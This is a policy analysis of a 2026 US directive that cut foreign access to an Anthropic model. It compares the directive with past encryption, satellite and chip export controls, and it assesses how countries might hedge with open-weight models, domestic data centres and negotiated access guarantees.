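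Demand for American models continued after strong Chinese ones became available. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Later in July 2026, according to Fortune, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable 5 to help build Kimi K3. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If the reports are right, even companies with good models of their own thought it worth evading a block to use American ones.

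### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess. For years the United States generally barred companies from exporting products with keys longer than 40 bits, because its police and intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. In December 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits and removed the limit for products that let a third party keep a spare key for the authorities.

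Export controls on encryption weakened the products that Americans could buy, a side effect familiar to Anthropic's customers. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to make separate versions for domestic sale and export.

Foreign companies were meanwhile building their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 of them in 35 countries, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Some sellers told customers that American products came with red tape and weak security, much as Sakana AI later advertised its freedom from export controls.

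These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. The researchers concentrated on finding new foreign products and did not update the American count, so their figures don't show whether foreign companies were growing faster than American ones. Product counts also don't measure sales. The government's 1996 study found that American software still dominated world markets, although foreign customers sometimes chose rival products that only looked stronger.

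The German firm Brokat provides better evidence that customers switched suppliers. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. According to a 1998 report by US government advisers, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint, Brokat won half of the European internet banking market and then expanded into other kinds of online commerce. Customers who came to Brokat for security also bought its other software, so the American companies lost more than encryption sales.

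The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that export controls on encryption could still work because the countries able to make advanced products mostly shared American security interests. The United States could hope to persuade Germany or Britain to adopt similar rules. The argument does not apply to open-weight AI models, because the most capable ones come mainly from China.

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of the limits, and new rules followed in January 2000. By 2002, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, exporters to most countries needed a licence only for code-breaking tools and for products that let customers insert their own encryption. Foreign development continued after the change. Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (2016) found that 546 of 865 products, or 63%, came from outside the United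 States, compared with 41% in the 1997 survey. The two surveys used different methods, but the foreign share would probably have fallen after 2000 if the controls had been the main reason for making encryption abroad.

### Satellites from 1999

In October 1998, Congress passed a law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, starting in March 1999. The law followed allegations that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. The rules applied to nearly every foreign customer, including those in allied countries, and to American parts inside foreign satellites.

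The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83% before the change and had fallen to about 50% by 2008, according to a count The Economist published that year. Other counts give different levels but also show a steep fall. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without the controlled American parts so that customers could launch them on cheaper Chinese rockets.

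American manufacturers blamed the rules, which made sales slower and less certain. But the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also cut orders, and European companies had been merging and improving with their governments' support. Market share is also an unstable measure, because operators ordered only about twenty large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change it a lot. The rules probably cost American companies some sales, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of the other factors. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter controls the next year.

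### Chips since 2022

The United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, along with much of the equipment for making them. It has since changed the limits several times. Critics say the ban gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

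Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, and the figure does not prove that Chinese production had grown, because a limit on Nvidia's sales would lower its market share even if Chinese production stayed the same. Production figures are more informative. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimated that in 2024 Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s, a model it had weakened to comply with the controls. Kessler was defending his agency's policy, but Chinese developers gave similar accounts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

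The chip controls may have encouraged Chinese chipmakers while still leaving China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* accepts that the controls impose real costs and delays, particularly where they cover chipmaking equipment, but argues that they no longer determine which country leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. That figure measures how popular the models are, not how much better they would be with more chips.

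Smugglers have also evaded the controls, as the $160 million case that Gomes cites shows. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns, on this evidence, that people would evade controls on open models too. Those controls would probably be easier to evade, because anyone can copy a model file without having to move hardware.

### How the June directive compares

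Four features help explain why people responded differently in each case.

| Restriction | Substitute | Cost of switching | Evasion | Were allies covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Copilot for code, little else | Low | Easy for individuals | Italy blocked its own residents |
| ChatGPT in unsupported countries | Few before late 2023 | Low | Easy with bought accounts | Mostly not |
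| OpenAI's China cut-off | Weaker local models | Moderate | Easy | No |
| Encryption limits | Many foreign products | Low to moderate | Easy for downloadable software | Yes |
| Satellite controls | European manufacturers | High | Hard | Yes |
| Chip controls | Weaker Chinese chips | High | Possible by smuggling | Mostly not |
| June directive | Other hosted models, soon GLM-5.2 | Low | Impossible during the shutdown | Yes |

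In all three AI cases, there is better evidence that people evaded the restriction than that they switched. Users in June could not evade it because Anthropic complied by turning the model off, and a VPN cannot reach a model that is off. A longer restriction might turn out differently. If a provider learned to tell foreigners from Americans and kept serving the Americans, resellers could sell that access to foreigners.

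Spies and criminals could buy these resold accounts, but a German hospital or a Japanese ministry is unlikely to run its security work through one. Such organisations would have to wait for access or switch to another supplier. It therefore matters that the directive covers allies, which makes it more like the encryption and satellite controls than the blocks on China.

The encryption limits are the closest match overall to the controls on AI models. They covered allies, constrained Americans as well, and applied to software that customers could replace fairly cheaply. The digital rights group EFF, which fought those limits in court, makes the same comparison and argues that both policies restrict the free exchange of ideas. But a company that had bought an encryption program could keep using it whatever the US government decided next, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a service they were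 already paying for. That loss may give foreign buyers a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

None of these cases shows what a years-long restriction on frontier models would do. The Italian block ended after four weeks, when open-weight models were still far behind ChatGPT. Users in China had never had official access to lose, and their own government also discouraged them from using foreign models. The older controls lasted long enough for rivals to respond, but a competing satellite takes years to develop, while open-weight models have recently matched the best hosted models on many tasks within months. The June usage data cover a shutdown that was too brief to show long-term effects.

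The studies also measured programmers' output, scientists' writing, product counts and market shares, none of which measures safety. In the encryption case, switching probably made allies safer. A German bank that bought Brokat's software in 1997 got stronger protection than the exported American browsers offered. If a German bank replaces Fable 5 with an unfiltered copy of GLM-5.2, it keeps control of its data, but its AI agents may become easier to hijack.

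## Withdrawal risk and what countries can do about it

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June 2026, but the law he relied on is still in force, and he or a successor could send another letter at any time. Foreign customers got their service back with no promise that they could keep it. For people who worry mainly about this dependence, a company that moves some of its work to an open-weight model is taking a sensible precaution, but under the four-step argument the same company is part of the danger.

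### Why restored access does not end the risk

Companies plan for suppliers that go bankrupt or break down. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these plans did not cover a supplier that obeys a government order and cannot restore the service itself. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, so paying a second cloud company would not have helped.

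Washington can also restore access for some countries and not others, which gives it bargaining power. A state might have to limit its dealings with China or buy American equipment to keep its access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of a US deal for a large AI campus.

Satellite navigation shows how far states will go to avoid such dependence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies never fully trust assurances about a service that one state controls. Europe also had industrial reasons for building Galileo. The comparison is limited because a navigation system stays useful for decades, while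 an AI model falls behind within months.

In June, France's president warned that governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Gabriel Attal, a candidate to succeed him, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

That article, published a week after the directive, argued that the immediate harm to Europe was small. It predicted that access would return soon, partly because the order also covered the foreign engineers Anthropic needed to develop its next models. It also argued that other models were good enough for most work in the meantime, apart from some cyber defence, and that American models were not yet deeply embedded in European public administration or critical infrastructure. Access did return soon, but the last reason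 will weaken as governments adopt more AI.

Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, went further, saying that "Europe is better off without these models" because they create serious cyber risks and have inadequate safeguards. AI Frontiers replies that defenders need frontier models to find flaws before attackers do, and that choosing not to use a model is different from being unable to get it. Salla's argument fits a worldwide shutdown better than a cutoff of Europe alone, which would still let attackers elsewhere use the models against European networks.

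Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that controls on models are futile because open-weight models soon catch up, and that the fear of losing access is therefore exaggerated. They reply that a restriction may fail slowly, and that a country is less protected while it waits. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about five months to match Mythos 5. At that pace, a country that lost access to a model would wait months rather than years for an open-weight equivalent, but the wait would begin again with the next model it lost.

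AI's cyber abilities might also level off, in which case an older model would suffice for longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model could complete its simulated attack on a company. Later results largely refute this objection, because two OpenAI models have beaten AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run.

The June directive may be a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later fits that prediction. But both actions came from one administration within one month, and the researchers acknowledge generalising from a single case.

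### What a country can afford to build

A country could eliminate the risk by training its own frontier models, but almost none can afford to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, a run will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and developers in those two countries made all fifty of the top-ranked models.

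However, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months as training methods improve. A determined country can therefore always build something like the previous year's frontier models.

These rates give a rough idea of how far behind a steady budget would leave a country. Suppose it matches the leaders once and then spends the same amount every year. The leaders' spending grows by a factor g each year, while better methods make everyone's computing a times as productive. After t years the country has aᵗ units of effective computing, and the leaders have (g·a)ᵗ. Finding the date when the leaders had only aᵗ gives the lag:

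lag = t × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

With a halving every eight months, a is about 2.8 a year. If g is between 2.4 and 3.5, the country would be 16 to 20 months behind after three years. Cheaper hardware would shorten this lag, but the calculation optimistically assumes that the country learns every new method as soon as the leaders do. Open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind the leaders, so the country would get a better model by downloading one than by training its own.

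Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish training a model from running it. They consider four kinds of control affordable for a country that has little AI capability today.

| Form of control | What it involves | Rough cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic data centres that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions |
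| Data and governance | Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and needs | Single-digit millions per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests of models, and people who can run and adapt them | Tens of millions a year |

The proposed strategy has six parts: negotiating guarantees of access, running models within the country, keeping open-weight models as a hedge, pooling capability with neighbours, training people, and maintaining basic cyber security. Under this strategy, a state with little money would put basic cyber security ahead of training any model, because a pound spent on security almost certainly buys more protection today.

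### What the hedge costs

Users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and some of these models have weak safeguards to begin with. How much this matters depends on whether a country uses an open-weight model as a fallback or as a replacement.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations keep using hosted models from at least two suppliers, store an open-weight model on their own computers as a fallback, and regularly practise switching to it. This would limit the added risk of somebody hijacking their AI agents to emergencies, whereas a company that replaces Claude with an unfiltered copy of GLM runs that risk every day. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the US president similarly told the country's own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

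The advice that the two hosted suppliers should preferably come from different producing countries is hard for some users to follow, because in practice it means one American and one Chinese supplier. A ministry that handles secrets could hardly send its requests to a server in China, so it would need the open-weight fallback more than a retailer would.

If a country uses Kimi as a hedge against losing access to US models, a national data centre can run it for hospitals and ministries and monitor their use much as Anthropic does for Claude. Criminals will have private copies of Kimi whether or not hospitals use it.

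Keeping a fallback ready costs money even when nobody uses it. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. At the cluster prices above, which work out at $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, these would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million before staff and electricity, so small organisations would have to share a cluster.

Whether such insurance is worth buying depends on how often cut-offs happen, how long they last and how much each day without the model costs the buyer. In a hypothetical example, a hospital group pays $1 million a year for a fallback that preserves 70% of the service's value during a cut-off. If an 18-day cut-off happens once every five years, the fallback saves the equivalent of about 2.5 days of service a year (0.2 × 18 × 0.7), so it pays for itself only if a day without the model costs the group at least $400,000 or so. If the cut-off instead happens once in twenty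 years but lasts a full year, the fallback saves almost 13 days a year, and the break-even cost falls to just under $80,000 a day.

Short interruptions are therefore a weak reason to keep a private fallback, particularly when another hosted model is available, as one was in June, but the case is much stronger for interruptions that are long or come in the middle of an attack. Averages can also understate the danger, because a government is most likely to withdraw a model during a dispute or just after the model shows an alarming new ability, when defenders may need it most.

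Hedging with Chinese models may also create a new dependence. Sharma (2026), *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the release of these models to the way the Chinese company Huawei won telecoms customers, in that the weights are given away and the technology around them is sold. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, likewise warns that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependence with another. Both warnings apply most to customers who also buy Chinese cloud services. A country that stores the weights and runs them on its own machines relies on China only for later versions, though that still matters because models become outdated so quickly.

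European regulators can do little about published model weights. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, yet anyone could still download the model. CEPS wants the EU to place obligations on sites such as Hugging Face, although other copies would still circulate.

### What governments have done

Many governments were already building on models trained by others before June. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects concern language models, and 40 of those disclose how they make their models, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the people who made the count. Seventeen train from scratch, 19 start from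 an existing open-weight model and four do both. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes, for example, that Singapore's national programme based a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

The table separates systems that exist from those that governments have only promised. Many of the working systems predate the directive, so they cannot be a response to it.

| Place | Measure | Status |
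|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol | Running |
| United Kingdom | Open-weight national model from a group of British firms | Due in late 2026 |
| United Kingdom | National supercomputer costing £750 million | Planned for 2030 |
| European Union | Four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each | Planned, with ambitions since reduced |
| European Union | Procedures for secure access to advanced models | Part of a July 2026 action plan |
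| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages | In use in health and education |
| India | Supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips | Established in 2026 |
| Singapore | National model based on Qwen | Built before June |

Japan is paying for some domestic models and computing as a fallback but remains tied to foreign suppliers, and when it lost Mythos, it first considered OpenAI. AI Frontiers cites the merger of Canada's Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha as a step towards shared capability among middle-sized powers. The merger does not by itself guarantee service to any government. AI Frontiers also suggests that governments buy computing together, as several European countries did with the Eurofighter jet.

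France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and Germany's equivalent agency has also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* takes this as a sign that Europe will move its national security data to European systems first and leave ordinary business on American ones. Agencies rarely choose such a supplier within weeks, so the directive probably did not cause these decisions, but they suggest that some European governments are willing to switch suppliers when the data are sensitive enough.

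Domestic data centres give countries less independence than their location suggests. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that the chips, frontier models and cloud software often remain under American control even in facilities that other countries build. About 70% of the projects CNAS counted have a foreign partner, usually an American one. In April, CNAS (2026) recommended that Washington calm fears of a "kill switch" with technical measures such as confidential computing, which hides a customer's data even from the cloud company. These measures protect against spying, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June.

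Negotiation has produced one clear result, ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in September. On 16 June, the conservative outlet Human Events had relayed a report that Washington would not give G7 allies the most advanced Anthropic models (Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026)). If the report was right, ENISA's access shows that this position did not last. But no published agreement prevents Washington from stopping the agency's access again.

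The German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over frontier AI before they lead to cut-offs. The group would build on a planned agreement between the EU and the United States to recognise each other's cyber security rules. The article also argues that controls on frontier AI cannot work without allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential chips and chipmaking equipment. It adds that existing export control groups act too slowly because they need consensus.

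Speed would also be a problem for the working group, since the June directive came only about a day after officials heard of Amazon's finding. A forum that meets every few months could agree on criteria and exemptions in advance. To prevent a repeat, it would also need a US commitment to consult before acting, which officials might not honour if they believed they faced an emergency.

### How the open-weight route could narrow

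Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded, but Moonshot could stop publishing new versions. If all good open-weight releases ended today, a model now five months behind the frontier would be 17 months behind in a year. The Chinese and US governments have both considered measures that would limit the supply of open-weight models.

In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Ten days later, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness", which some observers took to mean that China would not impose the limits. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that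 Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

China has good reasons to keep releasing model weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists several, including international prestige and the chance to undercut American companies' revenue. Webster adds that Chinese laboratories short of chips struggle to serve every customer while training new models, so it helps them if other people run the weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the releases, because China watches its internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. In August the best Chinese models were well behind American ones at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, which gives Beijing more cause for concern.

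On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and asked for comments by 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the official position that the draft is routine and targets no particular country. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Any strong programming model can find flaws, so the reach of that restriction depends largely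 on how officials define the category.

The Chinese draft treats open-weight models in roughly the opposite way to US law. US law exempts published weights, and Lutnick used it against hosted models. The Chinese draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that developers have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports, which implies that a developer could need a licence before publishing the weights of a new model that contains restricted technology.

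This would restrict the kind of access that is more useful to a country that wants a hedge. Its hospitals could keep sending requests to servers in China, but Beijing could cut off that service as easily as Washington cut off Fable 5. The hospitals might not get the next set of weights to run themselves. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Moonshot nevertheless published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the draft had not yet stopped releases of models with advanced hacking skills.

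In July, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The security case for restrictions, as CNAS (2026) presents it, rests partly on the weak safeguards that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models, although GLM-5.2 did better on some later tests.

Groups of technology companies opposed the proposal. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, asked officials to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its developer published the weights. It wanted stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates remotely than for Chinese weights that an American company hosts itself. Two days later Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed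 models creates single points of failure. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or open models, and would lose business under a ban.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied on 27 July that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic sought something milder than a ban. Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than America's, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights.

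A US ban could also affect foreign users if American cloud companies and download sites removed the models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and to keep enough computing power to run them.

### The options compared

Open-weight models from America or its allies would avoid both the risk of withdrawal and reliance on China. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion that autumn to build what it calls America's open frontier lab, according to State of AI. Other options include Amazon's Ergo and the models from France's Mistral. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It proposes letting American labs cooperate on security without breaking antitrust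 law if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.

A schedule would make planning easier for a ministry in Ottawa. But attackers would get each new model on the same day as the ministry, and they could strip its safeguards just as they can strip a Chinese model's. The tests could keep the most dangerous models back, but cyber defenders may want those models most.

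The table compares the main options for a country without a frontier developer.

| Option | Reliability | Capability | Safeguards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hosted model on ordinary terms | Washington or the provider can end access without notice | Best available to the public | Provider filters and monitors use | High usage fees |
| US hosted model with guaranteed access | Better, if Washington keeps its word | Best, if the guarantee covers new versions | Provider filters and monitors use | Usage fees and political concessions |
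| Chinese open weights | Nobody can withdraw a stored copy, but releases may stop | About three to seven months behind | Vary widely, and users can remove them | Low fees through a host, or own hardware and staff |
| American or allied open weights | Nobody can withdraw a stored copy, but releases are irregular | About six months behind for Ergo | Good in early tests of gpt-oss, but users can remove them | Low fees through a host, or own hardware and staff |

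Guaranteed access seems the best option in theory, since it combines the strongest models with a provider that watches for misuse. But the government making the promise could break it in the name of national security. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe make a cut-off more damaging to the United States by hosting data centres that American laboratories need, and remind Washington how much of the chip supply chain runs through allied countries. This might deter a long exclusion. It is less likely to prevent a sudden one, because Anthropic had plenty of foreign revenue to lose in June and still obeyed within hours. Withholding chipmaking equipment would also hurt the ally that did it.

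A country can use different options for different tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much cyber defence, such as sorting through logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. A national data centre could do that work with open-weight models, even during a cut-off. A negotiated guarantee would be most useful for searching a phone network for undiscovered flaws, which benefits more from the newest model. That ability also worried Lutnick enough to issue the June directive, so access to it is the hardest for an ally to secure.
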